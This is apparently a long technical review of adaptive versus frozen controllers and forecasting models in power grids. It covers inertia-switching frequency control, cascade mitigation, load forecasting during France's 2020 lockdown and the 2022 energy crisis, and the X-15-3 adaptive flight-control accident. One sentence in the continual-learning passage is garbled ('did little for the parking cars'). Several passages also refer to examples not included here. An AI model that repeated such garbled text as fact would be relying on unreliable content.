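A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and it falls faster when the grid has little inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators. Inertia changes through the day as wind and solar power replace those generators. In *Online Event-Triggered Switching for Frequency Control in Power Grids with Variable Inertia*, Feng, Cui and colleagues trained three neural-network controllers on the 39-bus grid, at 30, 100 and 500 per cent of its standard inertia, and then fixed their weights. During operation, an algorithm switches among the three without using the inertia as an input.

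The algorithm starts a selection phase when the frequency at any bus is more than 0.01 hertz off. For half a second, it tries controllers for 0.05 seconds at a time, scores each on frequency error and control effort, and makes those with better scores more likely to be chosen next. It then uses the most likely controller for three seconds, and repeats the selection if the frequency is still off. The algorithm has little to learn, because it updates only the probabilities of choosing each controller and leaves the networks' weights fixed.

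The researchers ran 100 simulations of 20 seconds, with a chance of a change in inertia every five seconds and sudden changes in the balance of supply and demand at 0.1 and 7 seconds. This was a hard test, because real inertia changes roughly hourly. Switching between the three controllers gave an average cost of 17.3, compared with 21.9 for using the best one throughout. An ideal switcher that always knew the inertia reached 14.5, so the algorithm achieved about 60 per cent of the possible reduction. Doubling the length of each turn left time for only five trials and raised the cost to 20.7, which removed most of the benefit.

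At the lowest inertia, the controller trained for standard inertia had a cost of 335, against 22.5 for the right one. The opposite mistake did little harm, since the controller trained for low inertia never had a cost above 24 at any level. An operator who could choose only one would choose the low-inertia controller. In a more detailed simulation, the algorithm settled on the standard-inertia controller after a disturbance at 7 seconds. Inertia later fell to its lowest level, but the frequency stayed within the threshold, so no new selection began. The grid would therefore have entered its next disturbance with the controller that did badly at that level, at least until the half-second selection corrected the choice.

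Feng and colleagues prove that the frequency stays stable under any sequence of choices, as long as inertia changes slowly enough on average. They note that, by the same proof, bounded measurement errors and delays have a bounded effect. The proof ignores the limits on each device's output, and the simulations did not include faulty readings. The score combines frequencies from every bus, so if a disruption delayed some of them by a tenth of a second, the algorithm would credit one controller with another's results.

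### Policies that researchers train beforehand

One such policy is the wind-farm controller that Mukherjee and colleagues trained with a detailed electrical simulator in the loop. Their test recreates a 2009 event in southern Texas, when the loss of a 345-kilovolt line left a wind farm connected only through a line with series capacitors, and the farm's controls and the capacitors began to exchange energy in a growing oscillation. The simulated farm delivers about 200 megawatts. The researchers set off the oscillation one second into the run by raising the farm's control gains, then switched on the trained network at five seconds. The network reads 0.4 seconds of filtered power output and sets a single gain shared by several control loops.

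The plotted oscillation becomes much smaller after the switch, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not quantify the reduction. They also do not compare the network with a simple rule that returns the gain to its earlier value when an oscillation starts. Such a rule might have worked nearly as well, since a raised gain caused the oscillation. Whether this counts as a frozen controller depends on what an analyst includes in the controller. The network's weights are fixed, but the network acts as an update rule that changes the wind farm's gain during the event. A simulation of the wind farm that left out the network would treat the gain as constant and miss the recovery.

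Controllers have more time to adapt when restoring supply after a blackout. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026) simulates a small network that a storm has cut off from the main grid. The network has 15 critical loads, such as hospitals, and four local sources: a battery, a solar plant, a wind turbine and a small gas turbine with limited fuel. Every five minutes for six hours, the control policy decides how much of each load to reconnect and at what power to run the battery and the gas turbine.

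The researchers trained the policy by meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that a little further training can adapt to a new case. They generated 60 cases with different demands and used 32 for training. On each training case, the program tried random changes to the weights and moved towards those that scored well. It then moved the shared starting weights part of the way towards the result, by a fraction that shrank from case to case. For a new case, the policy needs two to four more practice episodes, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary training.

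Each episode is a full six-hour restoration, so two to four of them would take 12 to 24 hours on a real network. The further training has to be done in a simulator before restoration begins, using a forecast of the case, and it does not respond to anything that happens later. Over 15 test scenarios, ul Abdeen and colleagues report that loads were interrupted for an average of 135 minutes with the meta-trained policy and 185 minutes with an optimiser that replans at each step from the latest forecasts. The meta-trained policy restored 96 per cent of the load, the optimiser 82 per cent, and a policy carried over from one case to the next without meta-learning 68 per cent. These comparisons do not include the meta-trained policy without its last few training episodes, so the contribution of that final adaptation is unknown.

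The starting weights sometimes put the policy at a disadvantage. On one of six test cases, its initial score was 69 points below that of the same training method without meta-learning, although it finished ahead on all six. The study also tested errors in the wind and solar forecasts, using the version without meta-learning. With perfect forecasts, the optimiser scored 20.0 and the trained policy 19.0. With 25 per cent error, they scored 12.9 and 16.6. The policy had trained on forecasts with the same level of error, so this result shows the benefit of training on imperfect data, not of learning in operation. No line fails during the simulated restorations.

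*PowerModelsGAT-AI* (Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues, 2026) adapted a neural network that predicts voltages and power flows. The network does not control the grid, but operators could use such a predictor to check quickly what an outage would do. It learned about outages in advance, from simulated cases with up to two lines or transformers missing. On a 14-bus grid, the average voltage error was 0.07 per cent of the nominal value for a model trained with such outages and 0.03 per cent for a separate model trained without them.

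This study tests continual learning on a new grid rather than on a new outage in a known one. The researchers trained the network on 12 grids and then adapted it to another with 1,354 buses. Ordinary further training cut the voltage error on the new grid from 13.0 to 1.4 per cent of the range of values, but the average error in generated power on the old grids rose by about 1,890 percentage points, far more than the whole range of true values. When the researchers mixed in stored cases from the old grids and added elastic weight consolidation, the error on the old grids rose by only 1.3 points, and the voltage error on the new one was 1.9 per cent. Elastic weight consolidation did little for the parking cars on its own, so the stored cases probably account for much of the benefit here.

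An operator who adapted such a predictor during a disruption would face the same choice between accuracy on the damaged grid and accuracy on the repaired grid. The operator would also have much less training data than the 2,000 simulated cases from the new grid, each of which came with a solution from a conventional solver. Ezeakunne and colleagues note that such solvers become less reliable when a grid is under stress, which is when an operator would most need new training cases.

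### A policy that meets a cascade

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, simulated cascades directly, in rounds. In records of real outages, rounds are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart. In each round, the model calculates r, the ratio of each line's flow to its limit. A line with r below 1 stays in service, one with r between 1 and 1.5 trips with probability 2(r − 1), and one with r above 1.5 always trips. If the grid splits into islands, the model balances generation and demand in each, cutting off customers where necessary. The cascade ends when no line is overloaded.

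The controller may disconnect one line per round or do nothing. Disconnecting a line redirects power, which may relieve another line that is about to trip. For a five-bus grid that has lost two of its eight lines, Zhou and colleagues calculated the best action in every possible condition. The outages spread if the controller does nothing, but under the best policy it disconnects one more line and the cascade stops. For grids of 14 and 118 buses, they trained a neural network on simulated cascades with varying demand and generation. They report that deliberate disconnections reduced the risk of cascades and that only a small subset of lines was worth disconnecting.

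The policy's usefulness depends on how it scores cascades. Each further round adds 1 point to the penalty, each lost line adds slightly less than 1, and lost demand adds its share of the total. Losing half of all customers therefore adds 0.5, less than losing one more line. A grid operator would probably weigh these differently, and a policy that reduces this penalty does not necessarily reduce the number of people without power.

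The network does not learn during a cascade, and it hardly could with so little data. A cascade of six rounds provides six decisions and six results, while the training method, PPO, normally learns from thousands. A controller that updated every few seconds on continuous readings would have more data, but the model does not simulate anything within a round.

### Events too rare to train for

Matthiesen and colleagues, whose radio network controller receives only coarse observations, give a theoretical reason why training beforehand may not be enough. Most training methods choose the parameters with the lowest average loss over everything that might happen. If a disaster affects a network for one hour in thirty years (about 263,000 hours), a mistake in that hour adds only about 0.4 per cent to the average loss, even if its loss is 1,000 times that of a typical hour. The disaster therefore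 has little effect on training. They prove that, for any given loss function, a rare event's contribution to the average loss shrinks to zero in proportion to its probability.

A designer who can name the event can avoid this problem by including it in the training data more often than it occurs. Zhou and colleagues do this by starting every simulated cascade from a list of possible outages. Matthiesen and colleagues accept that rare events already in the data can be given extra weight, but they are concerned with events nobody has thought of. For those, they consider online learning the only option with current statistical methods. The proof also keeps the loss function fixed as the event becomes rarer. If events ten times rarer also cause ten times the loss, their contribution to the expected loss does not shrink.

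Matthiesen and colleagues reach their conclusion in favour of online learning by ruling out the alternatives. They simulate no network and do not test a controller that learns after a disaster. They also assume that continuing to act as before will cause a considerable loss of performance. They themselves cite research in which two standard algorithms, deep Q-learning and PPO, failed to adapt to severe changes, though PPO did better when it detected the change and then explored more. A radio network could try this by testing unusual settings on a few handsets, but each test risks dropping calls when people need them most.

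### Four tests of the grid studies

To show whether adaptation limits or worsens a cascading failure, a study would need to simulate a controller that keeps learning as lines fail, using the readings it would actually receive, alongside any other learning controllers. It would also need to simulate the same event with learning switched off.

| Study | Do parameters change during the event? | Cascade model | Faulty readings | Other learners | Same controller without adaptation |
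|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Yes, every 6 seconds | No | Missing only | No | No |
| Fallah Dizche and colleagues | Yes, then frozen for later faults | No | No | No | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Only the choice among three controllers | No | In theory only | No | Yes, each of the three used alone |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | One gain, set by a frozen network | No | No | No | Only the seconds before switch-on |
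| ul Abdeen and colleagues | No, shortly before it | No | Forecast errors, on another version | No | No |
| Ezeakunne and colleagues | No, between grids | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Not applicable |

None of these studies measures the size of a cascade while controllers keep learning, though other researchers may have done so. The only controller tested in a cascade was not learning. The controllers that learned were also tested without other learners or false readings, and both omissions favour adaptation. With the eight batteries, a rule could pass every test alone and still fail in a fleet. Hu and colleagues did test policies on noisy measurements, giving them better estimates of demand, but those policies were frozen.

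### An experiment that would measure cascade size

The city with three power lines shows how the missing experiment could work and why its result is uncertain. The simulation would apply the tripping rule of Zhou and colleagues to the two lines that survive the lightning strike, with a round every ten minutes for an hour. The battery's gain K would start at 1. Its update rule could raise K when discharging lowers a high reading, and reduce K when discharging has no effect on the reading. By the second round, K would then be 2 if the meter works and 0.5 if the meter is stuck at 900.

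| Flow meter | K | Flow per line after the first round | Chance of losing another line within six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Frozen at 1 | 833 megawatts | 65% |
| Working | Learned, 2 from the second round | 800 megawatts | 16% |
| Stuck at 900 | Frozen at 1 | 800 megawatts | 0% |
| Stuck at 900 | Learned, 0.5 from the second round | 850 megawatts | 74% |

When one of the two lines trips, the other almost always trips too. Learning prevents most of the blackouts if the meter works but causes blackouts if the meter is stuck. The learning controller is safer overall if the meter sticks in fewer than about 40 per cent of such events, and the frozen controller is safer above that. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, but any real controller would have one, and finding it requires simulating both the update rule and the ways meters fail.

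On a realistic grid, the experiment would compare paired runs of each event with learning on, with learning stopped at the first outage, and with the parameters the controller had at installation. Each power line would have its own random numbers for the tripping rule. Meters would fail where the cascade cuts their power or overloads their communication links, because losing readings at random would make the test too easy. In further runs, controllers belonging to several owners would use the same update rule at the same time.

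The outcomes to record are the number of customers cut off, the number of lines lost, and how often the loss exceeds some large threshold, because learning could reduce the average loss and still make the worst cascades more common. Large cascades are rare, so comparing how often they happen takes many runs. Suppose one initial outage in 100 leads to a large cascade without learning and one in 200 with it. That difference would be twice its standard error after about 2,400 independent runs of each kind. If learning only prevented cascades, about 800 pairs of runs would be enough. If it prevented some and caused others, more pairs would be needed.

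The cascade model would also need finer time resolution, because damping gains and frequency controllers act within seconds, while the model of Zhou and colleagues jumps from one steady state to the next. A detailed simulation of the generators' swings, including relays that can disconnect equipment, would have to run after each line loss and pass the surviving grid to the next round. Zhou and colleagues say that another cascade model could easily replace theirs, so much of the work would be connecting existing simulators.

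## Forecasting models updated during the COVID-19 lockdown in France

France's first lockdown, in spring 2020, let researchers compare frozen and learning models during a real disruption. The grid operator publishes national electricity demand for every half hour, so anyone can test other models on the same period. The models compared here forecast demand and do not control equipment, but operators use such forecasts to schedule power stations.

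In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested several ways of updating the type of model that their employer, the French utility EDF, relies on most. The forecast error of such models rose from its usual level of about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent in the first weeks of the lockdown, and staff had to correct the forecasts by hand.

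### The model and two ways of updating it

The model is additive, meaning that it forecasts demand as a sum of separate effects. These are the effects of the day of the week, the time of year, the long-term trend, recent temperatures, and demand one day and one week earlier. Each half hour of the day has its own copy of the model, so each of the 48 copies receives only one new reading a day. Obst and colleagues trained the copies on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

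The first way of updating keeps the shape of every effect and learns only how strongly each one counts. This takes ten multipliers per copy, which a Kalman filter adjusts once a day:

```
miss = y − θ·f
gain = P f / (f·P f + σ²)
θ    = θ + gain × miss
P    = P − gain × (f·P) + Q
```

Here y is the actual demand, f lists the sizes of the ten effects that day, and θ lists the multipliers. P measures how uncertain the multipliers are, σ² is the variance of ordinary random errors, and Q sets how much the multipliers may change from one day to the next. A larger P or Q makes the filter learn faster.

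The settings are easy to compare for a single multiplier with an effect of size 1 and σ² equal to 1. If Q is zero, the filter is a plain running average. By March 2020 it had averaged about 3,000 days, so a month of new data would close only about 1 per cent of the gap between the old behaviour and the new. If Q is 0.01, each new day has a weight of about a tenth, which closes half the gap in a week. If someone adds 1 to P on the day behaviour changes, the first new day closes half the gap and the first three close three-quarters. A filter that gave every new day a weight of one half would also carry half of each day's random error into the next forecast.

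Obst and colleagues tried all three settings. They set Q to zero in the slow filter. In the faster one, they used the Q that best explained the training data, which did not include the lockdown. They then ran both filters again with a large one-off increase in P at the start of the lockdown.

The second way of updating, fine-tuning, can change every coefficient in the model, including those that set the shapes of the effects. Each day it starts from the coefficients learned before the lockdown and moves them 50 to 100 small steps in the direction that reduces the squared error on the lockdown data so far. Taking so few steps keeps the model close to the original, which is necessary because a few weeks of data cannot determine so many coefficients.

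### Which models recovered

The table gives the average percentage error for three periods: September 2019 to 15 March 2020, 16 March to 15 April, and 16 April to 7 June, by which time France had begun to reopen.

| Model | Before lockdown | First month | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Slow filter | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Faster filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Slow filter, given the break date | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
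| Faster filter, given the break date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Correction borrowed from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Italian correction, then French fine-tuning | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| Weighted mixture of models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

How fast the model updated mattered more than whether it updated. The slow filter updated every day but was no better than the frozen model in the first month. The faster filter removed about a third of the extra error that the lockdown caused, and about 60 per cent when it also used the break date. It was also slightly better than the frozen model in the calm months.

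The frozen model partly recovered without any update. Consumers' behaviour stabilised in the second period, and the model could follow the lower demand through two of its inputs, the previous day's demand and the previous week's. It resembles the networks that adapt with fixed weights in this respect.

Fine-tuning changed little except the coefficients that link each day's demand to the previous day's demand. The Monday coefficient fell sharply and the Saturday one rose. Before the lockdown, the model had learned that demand jumps between Sunday and Monday, but during the lockdown every day resembled a Saturday.

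The Italian correction relied on Italy locking down a week before France. Obst and colleagues fitted a similar model to Italian demand, fine-tuned it on data from the end of February onwards, scaled the resulting change in its coefficients to the size of French demand and added that change to the French model's coefficients. On 16 and 17 March, before there was French lockdown data to learn from, the corrected model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, against 2,674 for the faster filter with the break date and 3,005 for the frozen model. Its error then grew because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and in the second period it was almost twice the frozen model's. Fine-tuning the corrected model on French data removed this extra error.

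The mixture weights each model according to its recent errors. One member forecasts every day as if it were a Saturday. This model was poor by itself, with an error of 6.09 per cent in the first month, but it forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, so adding it cut the mixture's error from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent. In the second period, adding it raised the error slightly, from 1.44 to 1.49 per cent.

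People supplied much of the knowledge behind these results. Obst and colleagues set the break at 16 March, a day before the official start, because behaviour had already changed by then. They added the Saturday model after seeing the shape of daily demand. A forecaster could have known the lockdown date at the time because the government announced it, but a cascade starts without an announcement.

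### The same filters months later

A setting that works in the first weeks of a disruption can fail later in it. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes a contest, held from 18 January to 16 February 2021, to forecast electricity demand in an undisclosed place that uses 1.1 gigawatts on average. De Vilmarest and Goude set the break at 1 March 2020 and updated four types of model, including a neural network in which only the last layer changed. They also tried Viking, a filter that needs no break date because it estimates σ² and Q as it runs (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2021, *Viking*). The table gives the average error in megawatts.

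| Update | Autoregressive | Linear | Additive | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Slow filter, given the break date | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Faster filter | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Viking | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

The slow filter with a break date had done very well in France, but here it was worse than the frozen model for three of the four types. This is probably because it had discarded most of the information from earlier winters and was following an average of ten unusual months. After the break it learns fast for a few days and then slows down again, and by January each new day gets a weight of about 1/320.

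The team also adjusted its method by hand during the contest. On 8 February, for example, it relied only on the model that had been the best over the previous week. The team won with an average error of 10.84 megawatts, but its error would have been 10.51 if it had kept its first strategy throughout. De Vilmarest and Goude concluded that they had judged models on too short a period and should have trusted the automatic weights.

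De Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*, tested forecasts for 14 British regions over three years. They measured error as a fraction of the natural variation in demand minus local wind and solar output. The error of a model not updated after 2018 grew from 0.36 in 2019 to 0.64 in 2021. Retraining the model every day on all past data held the error at 0.38 in 2021, though this method, like a slow filter, adapts slowly to sudden changes. A filter held the error at 0.33 with far less computation.

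In seven American cities, de Vilmarest and colleagues also updated the forecast's range of uncertainty, using steps of different sizes, and found that updating too fast was worse than not updating at all. In 2020, the frozen version scored 0.32 (lower is better), a step of 0.01 scored 0.11, and a step of 0.1 scored 0.61. In 2021, the largest step scored 1.75 against 0.54 for the frozen version, and the best single step was 0.001, a tenth of the best step in 2020. Running nine step sizes at once and weighting them by their recent results beat using any one step size in both years.

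### The energy crisis of 2022

French electricity demand dropped again two years after the lockdown, when energy prices soared and many nuclear reactors were out of service. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) found in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* that demand from 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023 was 10.6 per cent below what the weather and the calendar would predict. Their retrospective analysis dated the main change to 10 October but also found a transition that began on 5 September, so a filter that needed a break date would have had no obvious one to use.

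*Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the period from September 2022 to February 2023 and found the same ranking as in the lockdown. The frozen additive model had an average error of 3.5 per cent, a slow filter 3.1, a faster one 1.9 and Viking 1.8. The paper's own online model, which refits its multipliers as smooth curves over time, reached 1.5. The researchers chose its settings on data from April and May 2020, so it began the second disruption with a learning speed suited to the first. This is a practical use for records of past disruptions, as long as the next one resembles them.

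In the 2023 study, adding mobile-phone data on how many people were at work reduced error less than updating the model did. The data lowered the frozen model's error only from 3.5 to 3.3 per cent, and the faster filter's from 1.9 to 1.7 per cent.

The grid operator, RTE, meanwhile updated its outlook by hand. It published a first analysis in mid-September and revised its assumptions about production and consumption month by month, according to its *Réactualisation des perspectives pour le système électrique pour l'automne et l'hiver 2022-2023* (2023). A simulation of that winter would need a timetable of these revisions as well as the automatic updates.

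### Finding the break automatically

An automatic detector could supply the date of the change, which people supplied in 2020, but only after enough evidence has accumulated. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, tested one on data from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. The detector raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 and dated the change to 9 March. That date is plausible, but the alarm came 27 days later, almost half the length of the French lockdown.

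Forecast errors are persistent, so a run of misses in the same direction can look like a break when nothing has changed. In Nikseresht's simulations, a detector that ignored strong persistence raised a false alarm after 75 days on average, although its threshold was meant to ensure at least 200. Allowing for persistence corrects this but delays detection. With a threshold that permits one false alarm in five years, a shift as large as a typical day's surprise takes about 16 days to detect if errors are not persistent and 350 days if they are strongly persistent. A shift twice as large takes 4 days and 14 days, respectively.

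The detector hardly changed forecast accuracy. The average error for PJM was 2.13 per cent with it and 2.12 per cent without it, because the rest of the model already corrected for recent errors. Nikseresht sees the detector's value in showing operators when demand shifted and by how much.

Detectors can also trigger retraining. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) compared frozen models of district heating demand with models retrained whenever a test signalled a change. Retraining cut the average error by 4.4 per cent in 2021 and by 18.4 per cent in 2024, as the original training data aged. The number of signals in a year did not predict the benefit. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), an industrial study of demand for computing capacity, retraining on a signal was mostly as accurate as retraining every month and took less time.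 In one case, however, the monthly schedule was significantly better.

All of these methods discard or discount old data, which makes forecasts worse if nothing has changed. *Online Conditional Vine Copulas* (2026) shows this in a simulation. Weighting all past data equally gave the best forecasts when the simulated relationship stayed constant, but discounting old data slightly was better when the relationship reversed partway through.

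### What a forecast can show about a controller

Because a forecast hardly affects demand, the lockdown comparison could test every model on exactly the same half hours, as in perfectly paired runs, and the models' own corrections could not set off a burst. A controller cannot be replayed on recorded data in this way, because different actions would have produced a different record.

The meters also kept working accurately while offices were empty, so each forecast error gave the filter correct information about demand. The filters that adapted faster performed best under these conditions, but they would also have adapted fastest to false readings from a stuck meter.

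A further reason for caution is that Obst and colleagues used actual temperatures instead of the forecasts available at the time, so every model's errors would have been larger in real use. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, a one-degree fall in winter raises French demand by about 2,400 megawatts. Demand is less sensitive to temperature in spring, but that figure is more than twice the roughly 1,060 megawatts by which the faster filter with the break date improved on the frozen model in the first month. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable, since de Vilmarest and colleagues used weather forecasts in their British study and updating still gave better results.

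Forecast errors affect the physical grid through the reserves that operators hold against them. If a forecast is 3,000 megawatts too high for a whole day, the surplus is 72,000 megawatt-hours, enough to fill the city's 600 megawatt-hour battery 120 times. Nikseresht used the same forecasts to schedule a New England storage plant in two ways. The plant exceeded its energy allowance on 36.7 per cent of days when the schedule treated hourly errors as independent, and on 4.1 per cent when it allowed for persistent errors.

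Even so, a forecaster who is wrong on Monday can update on Tuesday with the grid still running.

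## Adaptive flight control: the X-15 accident and later flight tests

An aircraft's controller has far less time than a forecaster to recover from a mistake. The X-15 was a rocket plane that made 199 flights for NASA and the US Air Force between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 14 kilometres, and it glided to a landing about 12 minutes later. Two of the three aircraft had stability systems whose gains the pilot selected. The third, the X-15-3, had a Honeywell MH-96 controller that set its own gains in flight.

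The X-15-3 broke up on 15 November 1967, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. According to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, this was the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### How the MH-96 set its gains

A control surface pushes harder in thick air than in thin air. On an X-15 flight, the pressure of the oncoming air could range from almost nothing to about nine-tenths of an atmosphere, so no single gain suited the whole flight. The MH-96 adjusted its gains without measuring the air. It did this separately for pitch, roll and yaw. The steps for pitch were as follows.

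1. The pilot moves the stick, and a circuit converts the movement into a desired rate of rotation, which builds up over about half a second.
2. A gyroscope measures the actual rate. The controller multiplies the difference by a gain and orders the tail surfaces to move by that amount.
3. A filter extracts from this order any oscillation at the frequency where the control loop starts to become unstable.
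4. The gain changer compares the size of that oscillation with a fixed level. It raises the gain if the oscillation is smaller and lowers it if the oscillation is larger.

The first two steps are the policy, and the last two are the update rule. Together they keep the gain near its critical value, the highest at which the loop is still stable. As the aircraft descends into thicker air, the control surfaces become more effective, a slight oscillation starts, and the gain falls. Parallel fixed-gain circuits set a minimum gain, and pilots found the handling acceptable even at that minimum. The designers had no proof that the rule was stable, since the stability theorems for adaptive controllers came later.

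The MH-96 also used its gain to switch the reaction controls on and off. These are small rockets that the pilot steers with above the atmosphere, where the tail surfaces have no effect. The rockets came on when the average gain rose above 90 per cent of the maximum and went off when it fell below 60 per cent, on the assumption that a high gain meant thin air. Anything that lowered the gain by mistake could therefore switch off the rockets in space.

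### Sixty-five flights

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights with the MH-96. Only two lasting failures affected the system's performance, and the pilot noticed one of them. Technicians found eight other failed components on the ground. The adaptation helped hide these faults, because when one of the two parallel channels failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate.

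NASA reported that the aircraft responded almost identically in nearly all conditions in the atmosphere, and that engineers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data to design the MH-96. The system also kept working when the airframe changed, including when an experimental coating made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other. On a ground simulator, engineers altered the aircraft's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, but pilots still rated it acceptable with the system on.

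In most phases of flight, however, pilots rated the X-15-3 about the same as the fixed-gain X-15s. It was clearly better in thin air, especially on re-entry, when its high gain damped oscillations before the air pressure began to climb steeply. This comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the MH-96 also held the aircraft's attitude automatically and blended rocket control with tail-surface control. An X-15 pilot credited these features with much of the improvement.

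The gain was away from its critical value most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contain some oscillation in the filter's band, so they pushed the gain down. On re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkages hid the first small oscillations, so the gain stayed at its maximum for too long.

On two flights before the accident, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. According to NASA's record of one of these flights, a modest pitch command, given while the pitch gain was far above its critical value, drove the tail surfaces to their top speed and set off a self-sustaining oscillation. Because the X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, they had no capacity left to control roll.

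### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a second-by-second timeline of the accident, and *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (Thompson and Welsh) describes what the MH-96 was doing. One minute after release, at about 27 kilometres, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc. Nobody had tested the probe for high-altitude conditions, because managers did not require such tests for equipment not critical to flight. The arcing caused electrical noise that lasted 2 minutes and 46 seconds.

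The noise repeatedly lowered the MH-96's gains, which switched off the rockets for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. No instrument showed Adams that they were off. Whenever he began a planned manoeuvre, the rockets happened to have just come back on, so the aircraft responded.

While rocking the wings for an experiment, Adams banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. He reported warning lights for the computer and the instruments. Just after the highest point, about 80 kilometres up, he changed to a left-hand stick that worked the rockets directly. His main attitude display was in a special, occasionally used mode, and he apparently read it as if it were in its normal mode. His corrections turned the nose further away from the flight path. According to Thompson and Welsh, the automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been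 on. Ground controllers kept telling him the flight looked good.

At about 73 kilometres the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound. The large stick commands and rotation rates masked the small oscillation that the update rule relied on, and all the gains rose to their maximum. A separate safety circuit treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees a second as a gyroscope failure. It switched off the yaw damper about ten seconds into the spin, even though the gyroscope was working.

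After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 kilometres, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees a second, or about one and a half seconds per cycle. Adams again had no effective control in pitch or roll. He did not reduce the gain by hand, and Thompson and Welsh suggest this was because the motion was violent and there was no warning. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds, or roughly eleven cycles, after the oscillation started.

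### Two explanations of the oscillation

Many specialists in adaptive control blamed the crash on the adaptation. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, a master's thesis (Dydek, 2007), presents the crash as evidence that early adaptive control lacked guaranteed stability, and as a reason why later theorists concentrated on stability. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) analyses how the MH-96 and the aircraft's dynamics might together have caused the crash. The thesis and an earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describe the simulation used in this work.

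The simulation includes the aircraft's full motion and a reconstruction of the gain changer. It represents the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifts off its heading, leaves its planned path and spins. Oscillations then appear in the signal that feeds the gain changer and keep it from adjusting the gain correctly.

Dydek and colleagues wrote that flight data from the crash were unavailable, so they worked from a history that drew on the radio transcript. But in 1970 Thompson and Welsh had published traces of altitude, pitch gain and servo position from the flight. The simulated sequence of events differs from the recorded one at every stage.

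| Stage | The flight, from NASA's accounts | The simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical fault | Noise for under three minutes, which lowered the gains and switched off the rockets | Permanent loss of most of one tail surface's effect |
| Heading error | A slow drift, then the pilot's own corrections in the wrong direction | The uneven pull of the weakened surface |
| Spin | Ended at about 37 kilometres | Never ended |
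| Oscillation | After the spin, with the surfaces at their top speed | In the gain changer's input, with no limit on surface speed |

The other explanation came from NASA's 2014 review and later work. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the adaptive system, and concluded that electrical, control and instrument failures had combined with poor design of the pilot's displays and controls. Orr and colleagues (2017) then reproduced the final oscillation in simulation. They found that adaptation was not a causal factor and traced the oscillation to filters whose designers had not allowed for the limited speed of the tail actuators.

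### What a speed limit does to a control loop

For example, if the controller orders the tail to swing once a second, a tail that can move at most 26 degrees a second will follow small swings exactly but fall behind on large ones.

| Ordered swing | Speed needed (degrees a second) | Actual swing | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 degrees | 13 | ±2 degrees | None |
| ±4 degrees | 25 | ±4 degrees | None |
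| ±10 degrees | 63 | ±6.5 degrees | 0.14 seconds |
| ±20 degrees | 126 | ±6.5 degrees | 0.20 seconds |

Flight-control engineers commonly design a loop to stay stable with an extra delay of an eighth of a cycle, which here is 0.125 seconds. A swing of 10 degrees uses up all of that margin. The surface is then still pushing the nose up when it should be pushing it down, and the oscillation sustains itself. A disturbance that needs a swing of only 4 degrees dies away in the same loop at the same gain.

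Filters add delay or require the control surfaces to move faster. The MH-96 needed a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies, to avoid exciting vibrations in the tail. According to NASA's 1971 account, this filter delayed the control signal enough to cause sustained oscillations. Engineers found an acceptable compromise only by weakening the filter and lowering the range of permitted gains. Other filters countered delay by making the controller respond early to changes, which requires faster surface movements and brings the surfaces closer to their speed limit.

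Engineers saw the effect of the speed limit before the MH-96 flew on the X-15, when they connected the real electronics and actuators to the X-15 ground simulator. Studies on analogue computers and test flights on an F-101 aircraft had not prepared them for it. They slowed the servos to match the tail surfaces, but a large command could still drive the surfaces to their limit.

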